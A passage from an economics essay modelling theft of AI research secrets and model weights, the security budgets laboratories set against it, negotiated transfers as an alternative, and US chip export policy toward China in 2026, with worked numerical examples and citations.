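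Laboratories that already train strong models are therefore the most likely thieves when the theft involves research secrets or distillation. The six Chinese companies in the agencies' advisory fit this pattern, since all of them develop their own models. A leading laboratory also can't limit its suspicions to poor or hostile states, because a domestic competitor or a company in a friendly country may be better able to use a stolen training method.

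Model weights attract a wider range of thieves than research secrets do. A rich state with large data centres but weak laboratories could gain more from weights than from any research secret. A criminal group with neither chips nor researchers can't use the weights itself but can sell them, so its v is whatever the best-equipped buyer will pay.

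## Where research, theft and protection settle together

A leader chooses its research and security budgets together, and a trailing state decides how much to steal after looking at the target. More research gives the trailing state more to steal. That makes protection more expensive, which makes research less attractive. The earlier formulas left out this feedback because they held either research or the chance of theft fixed.

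Suppose the leader spends K dollars on research and gets a technology worth B√K. A theft costs the leader a fraction ρ of that value and gives the thief aK dollars. The thief's gain per dollar of the leader's research, a, is low for a state that lacks the researchers or chips to use what it steals. The leader sets its research and security budgets first, and the thief sees both before acting. Under perfect security, the leader would invest K0 = B²/4 in research, and its profit would also be K0.

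The thief gives up if protection, d, reaches the deterrence level, which is now θaK. Below that level, the thief's best response gives a theft probability of q = 1 − √(d/(θaK)).

A leader that wants to stop all theft has to spend θa dollars on protection for every dollar it spends on research. Its profit is B√K − (1 + θa)K, which is highest when K = K0/(1 + θa)².

A leader that tolerates some theft earns B√K(1 − ρq) − K − d. Substituting the thief's response for q turns this into:

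(1 − ρ)B√K + ρB√(d/(θa)) − K − d

K and d no longer share a term, so the leader can choose them separately. It puts (1 − ρ)²K0 into research and ρ²K0/(θa) into protection, and theft succeeds with probability 1 − ρ/(θa(1 − ρ)). This probability reaches zero at θa = ρ/(1 − ρ), so the leader stops all theft when θa is at or below that value and tolerates some when it is higher.

The table sets ρ at 0.6, which puts the boundary at 1.5. All amounts are shares of K0.

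| θa | Research | Protection | Chance of theft | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect security) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 20% | 0% | 71% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 24% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 16% | 12% | 50% | 28% |

At 1.5, nobody steals anything, yet the leader has cut its research by 84 percent and spends more on guards than on researchers.

Halving θa from 3 to 1.5 stops theft but doesn't increase research spending. Only further improvements in security do that, so a government that judged a security programme by research budgets would see no effect until after theft had stopped.

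θ and a affect the leader only through their product, θa, so halving the usefulness of stolen technology has the same effect as halving the effectiveness of the thief's tools. But if a chip shortage halves both a and the return on the trailing state's own research, the two effects cancel out, as they did in the export-control table.

### Why research falls so far

With ρ at 0.6 and the chance of theft, q, fixed at 50 percent, the earlier formula puts investment at 49 percent of K0. At the same chance of theft, the joint model puts it at 16 percent of K0, which is the fixed-q formula's result when theft is certain.

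Suppose K0 is $10 billion and θa is 3, so that the best plan is $1.6 billion of research and $1.2 billion of protection. A laboratory that treats the 50 percent risk of theft as fixed would invest $4.9 billion instead. This makes the prize three times as large, so the thief tries harder and the chance of theft rises to 71 percent. The laboratory earns $1.9 billion, compared with $2.8 billion under the best plan.

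When some theft is tolerated and d stays the same, the rise in q exactly cancels what protection would have saved on the extra value. So the leader keeps only the fraction 1 − ρ of each additional dollar of value, as if theft were certain.

The exact cancellation depends on the assumption that the thief's gain grows in proportion to the leader's research spending. With square-root returns, doubling the technology's value takes four times the research, so the thief's gain also quadruples. The earlier assumption, that the gain grows only in proportion to the technology's value, gives 30 percent of K0 at the same risk. The first assumption fits a theft that mainly saves the thief the cost of repeating the research, while the earlier one fits a theft that mainly wins sales. Stolen weights can do either, so both assumptions are worth modelling.

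If ρ for the whole country is 1.2, as before, tolerating theft is never worthwhile. When θa is 3, the country would do best with $0.6 billion of research and $1.9 billion of protection, for a net benefit of $2.5 billion, compared with $0.4 billion under the laboratory's preferred plan.

### What the thief can see

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a laboratory's research from its computing contracts and products, but they know much less about its security. The next table compares three assumptions, with ρ still at 0.6. Each cell gives research as a share of K0, then the chance of theft, then the leader's profit as a share of K0.

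| θa | Thief sees both budgets | Thief sees only research | Thief sees neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 51%, 0%, 71% | 43%, 18%, 62% | 75%, 22%, 57% |
| 1.5 | 16%, 0%, 40% | 22%, 37%, 38% | 51%, 47%, 30% |
| 3 | 16%, 50%, 28% | 16%, 50%, 28% | 40%, 61%, 22% |

If the thief sees neither budget, it has to guess them, and in equilibrium it guesses correctly. The leader can then add research without provoking more theft, so the fixed-q formula is correct if q is set to its equilibrium value. The leader invests much more in this case but earns less. It would like to deter theft by doing less research and so leaving less to steal, but the thief can't respond to a cut it doesn't see.

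The middle column is probably closest to AI laboratories' situation. But its lower two rows are hard to reconcile with current research spending, since a laboratory facing those conditions would invest about a fifth of the secure amount. Either θa is well below 1.5 for frontier AI, or laboratories don't account for the thief's reaction.

### Bigger rewards and more spying

Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus (2022), in *Eavesdropping and Innovation*, solve a model in which research and spying also settle together. Firm A looks for a breakthrough that may be impossible. It becomes more pessimistic the longer it searches without success, and eventually gives up. Firm B can't make the breakthrough but can develop the final product once it knows the secret. At the start, B pays for a chance of placing an undetectable spy in A. The first firm to finish the product takes the whole reward.

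A larger reward encourages A to search longer. It also makes spying more attractive to B, because the product is worth more and A is more likely to find something. More spying then lowers what A can expect to gain from a breakthrough. Chen and colleagues prove that a larger reward always raises the chance of infiltration but can either increase or decrease research.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, raising the reward from 1.65 to about 1.9 makes A more persistent, so it gives up when it puts the odds of a feasible breakthrough at 37 percent instead of 39 percent. Raising the reward further to 2.3 brings that threshold back to 39 percent. The example's parameters imply that the chance of infiltration is about 3 percent at the lowest reward, 31 percent at the middle one, and 90 percent at the highest.

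The change in research is small, and it depends on a cost function under which each extra percentage point of infiltration costs B almost the same as the last, so a small rise in the reward causes a large rise in spying. Once infiltration is certain, it can't rise further, and a larger reward encourages research again. In the leader's model above, a higher B always increases research. The finding is a warning that part of the effect of subsidies or stronger patents might be to increase espionage, but it isn't a reason to expect them to reduce research.

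Detection helps A even when it finds nothing. If A believes there is a 50 percent chance of infiltration and runs a check that would catch a spy 60 percent of the time, a clean result lowers A's estimate to 29 percent. A can then search longer with more confidence.

### When more security backfires

According to *Economic Espionage* (Grabiszewski and Minor, 2019), more counterespionage can increase domestic research and reduce theft, as governments intend, but it can also reduce research and increase theft.

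The leader's model can produce a similar pattern if security rules slow down researchers. Suppose K0 is $10 billion, θ is 1, a is 3, and the laboratory starts with only $0.2 billion of protection. New rules raise protection to $0.8 billion but also lower the value of the technology by 10 percent at any given research budget. Research falls from $1.6 billion to $1.3 billion. The thief's spending rises from $0.78 billion to $0.96 billion because the technology is harder to steal but still worth stealing.

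The chance of theft still falls from 80 to 55 percent, so the drop in research is the more serious problem. A government can limit that drop by choosing protection that hinders researchers as little as possible.

Better protection can also reduce the two states' combined wealth. In the same example, every dollar of the leader's research is worth three dollars to the thief. The table shows the results, in billions of dollars, as the thief's effectiveness falls in steps.

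| θ | Research | Chance of theft | Leader's profit | Thief's net gain | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection useless | 1.6 | 100% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 50% | 2.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.67 | 1.6 | 25% | 3.4 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0% | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 0% | 7.7 | 0 | 7.7 |

When protection is useless, neither side wastes money on the contest, and the thief gets a valuable copy almost for free. Moderate protection blocks some of the copying but adds spending on both sides, and research doesn't increase. The two states together do better than with no protection only once θ falls below about 0.19. The leader gains from each improvement in protection, so the combined loss at moderate levels gives it no reason to hold back on security. That loss matters to someone who counts the thief's gain as a benefit, which few leading states would.

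Gonzalez (2007), in *Effective property rights, conflict and growth*, derived the stronger result mentioned earlier, that more security can make everyone worse off in a growing economy. In his model, many identical people divide their wealth among consumption, productive investment, guarding and predation. Guards are at least as effective as predators, and their advantage determines the share of output that owners keep. The harm arises because every dollar of investment attracts guarding and predation, and no individual takes that extra cost into account.

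In an example calculated from Gonzalez's equations, m is 1 and people value the next period's well-being at 88.5 percent of the current period's. If guards are no better than predators, owners keep half of their output. People invest 44 percent of all output, spend another 44 percent on guarding and predation, and consume 11.5 percent. If better guards let owners keep three quarters, investment rises to 66 percent but spending on conflict falls only to 33 percent, which leaves 0.4 percent for consumption. The economy then grows faster, but not enough to make up for the low initial consumption, and people's lifetime welfare falls as much as it would from a permanent 14 percent cut in consumption. Full security would make everyone better off. Gonzalez concludes that a society with badly protected property may need substantial reform, since piecemeal steps can make people worse off.

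Gonzalez's result comes from a model economy that consumes less than half a percent of its output, which should make a modeller suspicious. *Conflict, Growth and Welfare* (Alptekin and Levine, 2009) shows that the result depends on two assumptions, a risk-aversion parameter of exactly 1 and capital that wears out completely in every period. When Alptekin and Levine raised the parameter to 1.1, or let a fifth of the capital survive, more security improved welfare throughout in their examples. The growth models they cite use a parameter between 1.5 and 3 and let 80 to 90 percent of capital survive each year. Gonzalez's finding therefore shows that more security can in principle reduce welfare, but it gives little reason to fear better protection of AI.

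### When both sides gain from spying

Whitney and Gaisford (1999) found in *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage* that two countries that spy on each other may both be better off. Espionage transfers technology and can cut the spying country's costs. If each country has technology the other lacks, and neither loses what the other copies, mutual theft resembles an exchange without a contract.

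Two states that steal each other's technology can both gain, even though they do less research, if being copied doesn't hurt the owner too much. Suppose that under perfect security two equal states would each spend $10 billion on research and earn $10 billion net of that spending. Now suppose each has a 50 percent chance of copying the other's technology, and a copy is worth 40 percent of what the original is worth to its owner. If an owner who is copied loses 20 percent of the technology's value, each state cuts its research to $8.1 billion but earns $11.7 billion, so both gain as long as spying and security together cost each of them less than $1.7 billion. If the owner loses 60 percent, each state cuts its research to $4.9 billion and earns only $7.7 billion. Even if spying and security are free, both states are worse off than under perfect security once the owner's loss exceeds about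 36 percent.

Mutual gains are therefore most likely between countries whose companies hardly compete or whose technologies complement each other. They are unlikely between the United States and China, because the two countries' AI laboratories build similar products and their governments worry about military use as well as sales.

Whitney and Gaisford also find that economic espionage generally benefits consumers, because cheaper production and more competition lower prices. A model that adds up only the two producers' payoffs leaves out this benefit.

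Spying can also keep a race close. *Industrial cyberespionage in research and development races* (Stupak, 2023) models a research race in which competitors can break into each other's systems. The spying has an ambiguous effect on total investment and on the companies' expected payoffs, and under some conditions it may even improve the final product.

Theft can increase research by lowering the follower's costs and reduce it by shrinking the prize, and the two effects can cancel out. Suppose a leader and a follower compete for a prize of 100 under the ratio form with m at 1, and a unit of research costs the leader 1 and the follower 3. The follower has little chance of winning, so the leader can do less research, and together they do 25 units. If theft lowers the follower's cost to 1, total research doubles to 50 units. But if copying also halves the winner's prize, the total falls back to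 25. A larger loss of value would reduce total research below its level without theft.

This is another form of the escape-competition effect, and it occurs only if theft helps the follower do research. A follower that just copies each release puts no pressure on the leader to find something new.

### Several laboratories

A thief that needs only one frontier model will go to the laboratory with the weakest security. Suppose two laboratories have equally good models, each worth $4 billion to the thief, and each laboratory would lose $4 billion if the thief chose it. With θ at 1, each faces the same situation as the laboratory in the earlier example, which spent $1 billion on protection and had a total expected cost of $3 billion.

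If both laboratories spend $1 billion, each can divert the thief to the other by spending slightly more. They can keep outbidding each other until protection costs $3 billion, at which point staying safe costs as much as being the victim. If one laboratory publicly commits to $3 billion first, the other's best response is to spend $1 billion and take the risk. One laboratory then has three times the protection of the other, even though they are equally valuable.

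If the laboratories choose their budgets at the same time, no fixed pair of budgets is stable. Each laboratory randomises between $1 billion and $3 billion and spends $2.5 billion on average. The thief has about a 25 percent chance of succeeding against at least one of them.

Most of this money is wasted from the laboratories' joint point of view, because it only affects which of them the thief robs. An owner of both would spend $250 million on each. But a state that would lose $10 billion from a theft would want about $1.6 billion spent at each. Rivalry over who gets robbed can therefore push protection above what the state wants, whereas a laboratory on its own buys too little. Rivalry has less effect if a stolen copy of one laboratory's model also takes customers from the other, because each laboratory then gains less by diverting the thief to its rival.

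The example assumes that the thief will steal from somebody. In the two-sector model that Gonzalez uses, people can give up predation and become producers. Protecting one target can then make the other safer too.

If one sector is twice as productive as the other and guards are no more effective than predators, the model's equations imply that producers keep 47 percent of their output in the more productive sector and 76 percent in the other. If guards become twice as effective in the more productive sector alone, these shares rise to 61 and 93 percent. Some of the predators that the better guards drive out take up production instead of moving to the other sector.

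Which case applies to AI depends on the thief. A company under pressure to match a particular model will probably try the next laboratory, as Anthropic says Z.ai did. A company with a decent research team may go back to research if every source becomes harder to copy. A government can encourage this return to research by raising the minimum security at all its laboratories.

Competition among laboratories also affects how much a government should spend on protecting them. In *Market must be defended* (Barrachina and Forner-Carreras, 2022), successful espionage lets a foreign company enter a domestic market and harms domestic welfare. The best counterespionage effort is always positive, but it falls as competition increases. One likely reason is that another entrant takes less profit from a crowded market than from a monopoly. For AI, this reasoning applies to lost sales but not to military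 harm, which doesn't shrink when the stolen model's owner has more competitors.

The thief may also be an independent hacker who sells the stolen research. Chen and colleagues show that A researches more under this threat than when its rival, B, spies directly. The hacker can sell the breakthrough to B or take money from A to keep it secret, and competition between the two sets the price. If B is willing to pay more, the hacker receives only what secrecy is worth to A, so the hacker puts less effort into hacking than B would. If A is willing to pay more, it can pay to avoid having a competitor. Both cases require the hacker to keep a promise to deal with only one buyer. A hacker who can copy the stolen file has a strong incentive to break that promise, so Chen and colleagues' result may not apply to stolen weights.

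### Play over many years

States that deal with each other repeatedly can have reason to refrain from thefts they would commit in a single encounter. Suppose two states each earn $10 billion a year if neither steals and $7 billion if both do. A state that steals while the other refrains earns $13 billion a year until its victim finds out, after which both steal forever. If the victim finds out after a year, each state does better by refraining as long as it values next year's money at 50 cents or more on the dollar. If the victim takes four years to find out, that figure rises to about 84 cents.

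Slow discovery of break-ins is a serious obstacle to an informal truce that relies on retaliation. Kao and Tadepalli quote a 2011 McAfee report, which claimed that most victims rarely discover a break-in or its effects. McAfee sells protection against break-ins and had an interest in saying so, but such a truce would need much better detection than the report describes.

Restraint is also harder to maintain between unequal states. A leading state can't do much damage by stealing back from one that has little worth stealing, so it has to threaten something else, such as sanctions.

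Patience can also make a side more willing to fight, because, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain, fighting can change the two sides' positions for years to come. In the example, suppose a single theft also brings the thief an extra $3 billion in every later year. That would offset the whole cost of the broken truce, so no amount of patience would make restraint worthwhile. A stolen training method is more likely to have such lasting value than a copy of one model.

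Repetition can also make a leader's protection credible. Suppose K0 is $10 billion, ρ is 0.6 and θa is 0.4, and the trailing state has given up theft because it has seen strong security. The leader could quietly dismiss its guards and save $2 billion. If the trailing state finds out a year later and never trusts the leader's security again, the leader loses about $0.9 billion every year after that. It keeps the guards if it values a dollar next year at 69 cents or more today. If θa is 1.5, the threshold rises to 92 cents, because the leader saves more by dismissing the guards and loses much less each year once trust is gone. A leader facing strong attackers therefore has a greater need for security it can't easily undo.

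*Social Composition, Social Conflict, and Economic Development* (Strulik, 2005) models groups that consume, invest and may fight over resources. The groups respond only to current conditions, so they cannot threaten retaliation. In the long run, conflict among equal groups stops investment and growth. If the groups differ in size, a large majority may remain peaceful even though others keep challenging it, much like a leading state that tolerates some theft while continuing its research.

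The timing of a theft also matters when the thief has only one good chance, for instance because breaking in would use up a rare software flaw. In an extension of their model, Chen and colleagues let B enter A's systems once, for an instant, at a time of its choosing. If B enters too early, there is nothing to steal, and if it waits too long, A has already finished the product. A fixed date would be predictable, so B picks a random time within a window. A researches at full speed before and after the window but slows down during it. In this version, B's threat delays A's learning but doesn't reduce how much A eventually learns. A modeller who compares only total research spending would miss this delay, which could matter a lot in a field where a lead lasts seven months.

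## When a negotiated transfer beats theft

Both sides lose what they spend on theft and protection, whether or not the theft succeeds. If the leading state sold its technology instead, the trailing state could avoid hiring hackers, the leader could employ fewer guards, and they could share the savings. The price they can agree on depends on what each would get without a deal.

### Settlement in the shadow of conflict

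Garfinkel and Skaperdas model such bargaining in two stages. Both sides first buy guns, then negotiate, and they fight if the talks fail. Neither accepts less than it expects to get from fighting, so the guns affect the deal even if nobody fires them. Economists call this "settlement in the shadow of conflict."

If open conflict wastes half of the butter in the guns-and-butter benchmark, with 100 units each and m at 1, two sides that expect to fight still buy 50 guns each. The waste halves the gain from a gun, but it also halves the value of the butter each side gives up for it. The two sides make 100 units of butter, 50 survive, and each side can expect 25.

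If the two sides expect to divide the butter according to their chances of winning, they again buy 50 guns each, because a gun changes a side's share exactly as it would change its chance of winning. But no butter is wasted, so each side gets 50.

They could also split the surplus equally. Each side then gets what it could expect from fighting, plus half of the butter that fighting would have wasted. If p₁ is side 1's chance of winning, its share of the butter is:

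0.5p₁ + 0.25

Guns now affect only half of the division. When both sides have G guns, one more gun for side 1 raises p₁ by 1/(4G) and side 1's share by 1/(8G). The pot is 200 − 2G, so side 1 gains (200 − 2G)/(8G) units of butter from the extra gun. It also loses half a unit, its share of the butter that the gun replaces. The gain equals the loss when G is about 33.

| | Guns per side | Butter left for both | Income per side | Income as a fraction of the average resource |
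|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conflict | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Deal, divided by winning chances | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Deal, surplus split equally | 33 | 133 | 67 | 0.67 |

Each side gains 42 units by moving from the first row to the last, 25 from avoiding the destruction and 17 from buying fewer guns. If fighting wasted 90 percent of the butter, each side would buy only 9 guns under an equal split of the surplus and would get 91 units. If fighting wasted nothing, each side would get 50 units in all three rows.

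### Why the rule of division matters

Each side decides how much to arm based on how the butter will be divided, so a rule that rewards guns less leaves more butter. Equal division without guns would be best for the two sides together, but if only one side had a few guns, it could insist on splitting the surplus instead and get 75 percent of the butter. Equal division therefore holds only if both sides treat it as a norm.

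Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a study by Anbarci and colleagues that compares three division rules in a setting where the two sides' resources are more useful combined. The more a rule depended on what each side could get by fighting, the more both sides armed. Splitting the surplus equally led to the most arming.

A licence for AI technology could create a similar problem. If a buyer gets a discount because it has good hackers, it has a reason to keep them and hire more. Charging every buyer the same published price avoids this.

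### The price of a copy

Suppose the leader transfers its technology for a price P, and both sides then stop spending on theft and protection. The trailing state gets v − P instead of qv − T, so it will pay at most (1 − q)v + T. The leader gets P − L instead of −qL − d, so it needs at least (1 − q)L − d. Their joint gain from the deal is:

(1 − q)(v − L) + T + d

A sale transfers the technology with certainty, whereas theft succeeds only with probability q. If the buyer's gain from the technology is smaller than the leader's loss, this higher chance of transfer leaves the two worse off in total, so a sale beats theft only if the savings on theft and protection outweigh that added loss.

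In the earlier illustration, a successful theft was worth $4 billion to the thief and cost the laboratory $4 billion. Each side spent $1 billion, and the theft succeeded half the time. The thief would pay up to $3 billion for a legal copy, and the laboratory would accept anything above $1 billion. If they split the gain equally, the price is $2 billion. With free, perfect security, the laboratory could have charged $4 billion, so the threat of theft halves the price.

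The laboratory ends up $1 billion better off than without the deal. But the rest of the country, which would lose $6 billion if the technology got out, goes from a 50% chance of that loss to a certain one. A government therefore has good reason to block some sales that a laboratory would agree to. If the government could instead deter the theft completely for $4 billion, it would need at least $6 billion to agree to the sale, and the buyer wouldn't pay more than $4 billion.

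A deal also saves less if it comes late. Once both sides have spent their money, the joint gain is only (1 − q)(v − L), which is zero for this laboratory.

Talks can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If the thief thinks it has a 90 percent chance of success, it will pay no more than $1.4 billion. If the laboratory puts that chance at only 10 percent, it won't accept less than $2.6 billion. Each side could try to correct the other's estimate, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that both have an incentive to look tougher than they are, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

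Even well-informed parties may prefer to fight if winning would remove the rival for good. In a two-period version of the model, the winner of an early war no longer needs guns. With m at 1 and both periods equally important, the two sides choose war unless it would waste at least a fifth of what they are fighting over. A state that expected a stolen AI model to settle the AI race might reason the same way. But copying a model does not remove the leader, so the case for fighting is usually weaker than in the two-period version.

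### Why information is hard to sell

If a customer stops paying, a laboratory can't reliably take back its technology the way a dealer repossesses a car. It can't make the customer forget a training method, and it would struggle to confirm that the customer had deleted every copy of a file.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described an earlier obstacle, which is that a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until after getting it, and by then no longer needs to pay for it. He suggested that buyers might instead estimate its worth from the average value of similar information in the past.

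The market for training secrets can be ruined if buyers can't tell which secrets are valuable. Suppose half of the secrets on offer are each worth $100 million to a buyer and the other half are worthless. The buyer will pay at most $50 million for any one of them. An owner who would lose $60 million by sharing a good secret then refuses to sell, which leaves only the worthless ones.

Arrow's paradox matters most for a research secret that fits into a sentence, since describing it honestly to a buyer reveals it. It matters much less for a finished AI model, because a buyer can pay for access and test the model before bidding for the weights.

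Arrow also noted that any single buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost. Legal protection helps only partly, since using information tends to reveal some of it and employees take it with them to other companies.

*Expropriation and inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) shows that an inventor may still get paid after telling a buyer everything. Suppose an idea is worth $100 million to a company that has it alone, but only $30 million each to the company and a competitor if both have it. If the company learned the idea and refused to pay, the inventor could sell it to the competitor for up to $30 million, which would cost the company $70 million. The company therefore does better to pay the inventor $30 million to keep quiet.

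An AI laboratory would find this threat harder to use because it competes with the companies it might tell. If the laboratory would lose $50 million in sales by selling a competitor another copy of its technology, and the competitor would pay only $30 million, the first buyer can safely ignore the threat. The threat is more believable for an older model that no longer earns much.

*The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) studies inventors who reveal only part of an idea and post a bond, which they lose if the buyer earns nothing from the idea. Because buyers can use the disclosed part for free, an inventor who discloses a lot signals that the rest is valuable.

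We can calculate the cost of this signal from their payoff rules. Suppose two companies each have a 20 percent chance of developing a product, which earns $1 billion if only one succeeds and nothing if both do. The full idea would raise a company's chance to 80 percent. The inventor discloses enough to raise both companies' chances to 40 percent. The company that gets the rest can then expect 0.8 × 0.6 × $1 billion, or $480 million, and the other can expect 0.4 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $80 million, so each would pay up to $400 million for the rest. If they had known the value of the idea without any disclosure, they would have paid up to $600 million. An inventor with a smaller bond has to disclose more and earns less.

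A laboratory can use a limited demonstration for the same purpose, but the demonstration also helps imitators. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) studies this problem for innovators with weak legal protection.

### A promise not to steal

A buyer may also take the deal and go on stealing. The leader can't easily check whether the theft has stopped, because the same hackers can work on other targets and a well-run theft leaves few traces. The leader will probably keep its guards, so the saving from dropping them, d, no longer counts toward the joint gain. In the laboratory example, the lowest acceptable price rises from $1 billion to $2 billion and the joint gain halves to $1 billion.

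Selling access year by year lets the leader deter theft by threatening to cut off the buyer. Suppose access is worth $1 billion a year to the trailing state, net of what it pays, and the state values a dollar next year at 80 cents today. Access from next year onward is then worth $4 billion today. If a theft carries a 25 percent chance of being caught and losing that access forever, the expected loss is $1 billion, and the state refrains from any theft that would bring it less. If the chance is 75 percent, it refrains from thefts worth up to $3 billion. A single payment for a copy of the weights doesn't deter theft this way, because the leader has nothing left to withhold.

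### Four forms of transfer

| Form | What the recipient gets | What the owner can still withhold | Main risk to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed access | The model's answers | All future answers | Distillation |
| Chip sales | Computing power | Later deliveries and newer chips | The recipient trains and runs competing models |
| Joint venture | Know-how and trained staff | Later technology | The partner becomes a competitor |
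| Open release | The weights, free of charge | Only models it hasn't released | Every other rival gets them too |

Chips avoid most of the problems with selling information. A buyer can test one before ordering thousands. Nobody can copy a chip cheaply, and one that goes to China can't also run in Texas, so the seller can count what it has transferred.

Licensed access keeps the weights with the owner but leaves the model open to distillation. A higher-priced licence that allowed some training could turn a distiller into a paying customer, but it would be attractive to the owner only if the extra revenue exceeded the sales lost to the resulting model.

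Releasing a model openly makes stealing it pointless. Arrow argued that free distribution is the best use of information that already exists, as long as passing it on costs nothing. But free distribution gives nobody a reason to pay for the next piece of research, and Arrow's argument leaves out military harm. A laboratory can limit these drawbacks by releasing models that are a generation old.

### Technology in return for market access

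China has long run the largest exchange of this kind, letting foreign companies into its market if they transfer technology, often through a joint venture with a Chinese company. *Quid Pro Quo* (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, 2015) analyses this policy.

A company that stays out of a foreign market can give up a large share of its sales. Prescott (2015), in *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*, gives the example of General Motors, which sold over three million vehicles in China in 2014, more than 30 percent of its worldwide sales. All the major foreign carmakers produced there through joint ventures in which they held a half share. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it agreed to stop demanding technology in exchange for market access, but Prescott considers the rule difficult to enforce because the negotiations are secret and companies have little to gain by complaining.

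Holmes and colleagues couldn't observe the terms, so they built a model of the world economy and inferred from actual foreign investment what transfers China must have required. They estimate that by 2010, Chinese companies had obtained more than half of all the technology they owned from foreign companies. They also estimate that the policy had reduced the stock of knowledge in advanced countries by about 5 percent, because companies that expected to give up part of their technology invested less in it. Both estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how companies invest.

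A 5 percent fall is small compared with the effects of theft in many of the earlier illustrations. If the stock of knowledge represents the technology's value, the simple investment formula would give the same fall for a theft that took a tenth of that value and happened half the time.

The harm stayed limited partly because the deals usually gave the Chinese partner rights only within China. Holmes and colleagues found evidence of this in patents that a Chinese company and its foreign partner owned jointly. Virtually all of these patents either had no counterpart abroad or had one that named only the foreign partner. General Motors, for example, could share a car design with its partner in Shanghai without competing against the same car in the United States.

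AI technology would be harder to confine to one country than a carmaker's technology. A company can sell a model's answers over the internet without building a factory or shipping anything, and a court can't easily tell which training methods went into the model. An AI laboratory considering a joint venture in China should therefore expect a larger loss than a carmaker would, unless the technology it transferred was useful only there.

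According to Prescott, threatening to impose the same terms on Chinese companies wouldn't have changed much, because China had little advanced technology to lose. He expected China to become more interested in protecting intellectual property as it grew richer. China now has far more AI technology to protect than it had in 2015, but the distillation allegations of 2026 suggest that this interest hasn't yet outweighed the benefits of copying.

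### Chip sales to China in 2026

The United States tried a limited transfer of computing power in 2026. On 13 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, said it would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case if the sales met security requirements. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents this as carrying out a decision President Trump announced in December 2025.

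The US government also took a share of the money. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips went through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Associated Press' *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026) describes an earlier deal in which Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China. Such payments can compensate the country for harm that the seller ignores. But a 25 percent tariff on $1 billion of sales raises only $250 million, so the tariff alone can't cover harm greater than that.

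Governments can also offer concessions in exchange for technology. In the trade truce that preceded the H200 decision, China halted its most sweeping export curbs on critical minerals. In return, Trump paused for one year a rule that restricted access to advanced technology for more Chinese companies, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*. Each side can reverse its concessions if the other breaks the agreement.

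In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, China approved the first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

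Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's licensed sales to China then reached $2.4 billion in its third quarter. On 17 November, the company said it had stopped shipping these chips to China.

China had also been reluctant to buy, and had refused most H200 deliveries, according to Technopolis News. It quotes the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, who says Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry. This fits the bargaining model. Relying on chips that Washington can cut off gives Washington leverage over China, which makes the chips less attractive to Beijing at any price.

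Chinese laboratories also had other ways to get computing power. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. An export lawyer it quotes thinks the training may have happened in data centres abroad. A company that can rent better chips in another country has little reason to accept difficult terms for an H200.

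The United States moved to close that route with a new rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) describes it as a way to stop companies from getting around export controls through remote computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some US-owned buyers.

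The rule leaves China worse off if it refuses a deal, which should raise the price it would pay for legal chips. But the rule took effect two days after Nvidia announced that it had stopped selling them. With no legal offer left, smuggling and spending on Chinese chips are both likely to increase.

### Fewer thefts or more capable thieves

A negotiated transfer may give a state less reason to steal, since it can buy what it wants, but the state may also learn from what it buys and become better able to use whatever it steals next. The two effects can be compared in one formula.

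Suppose the leader sells a weaker version of its technology and protects the best version well enough to deter all theft. The weaker version is worth b to the trailing state and does h of harm to the leader's country. It also changes the thief's gain from stealing the best version by Δv, which changes the cost of deterring that theft by θΔv. The joint gain from the sale is:

b − h − θΔv

In the earlier example, the best version was worth $4 billion to the thief, θ was 1, and deterrence cost the state $4 billion. Suppose b is $2 billion and h is $1 billion. If the weaker version meets half of the thief's needs, v falls to $2 billion and the leader saves $2 billion on protection. The joint gain is $3 billion, and the leader would be $1 billion better off even if it gave the weaker version away. If the recipient instead learns enough from the transfer to raise v to $5 billion, protection costs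 $1 billion more and the joint gain is zero.

Chip sales have the opposite effects to export controls. They raise both r, the return on the trailing state's own research, and v, the value of what it steals. The table applies the earlier formula for theft spending, starting from v = $20 billion and r = 1, with d = $4 billion and θ = 1. It assumes that the state can use what it steals without research.

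| Effect of the chip sale | Theft spending | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| No sale | $4.9 billion | 55% |
| r doubles, v rises by half | $3.7 billion | 48% |
| v doubles, r rises by half | $6.3 billion | 61% |

A laboratory short of chips for training will probably resemble the second row, while a state that plans to run a stolen model for millions of users will resemble the third. Even in the second row, each successful theft may harm the owner more than before, because the thief can use the copy more widely.

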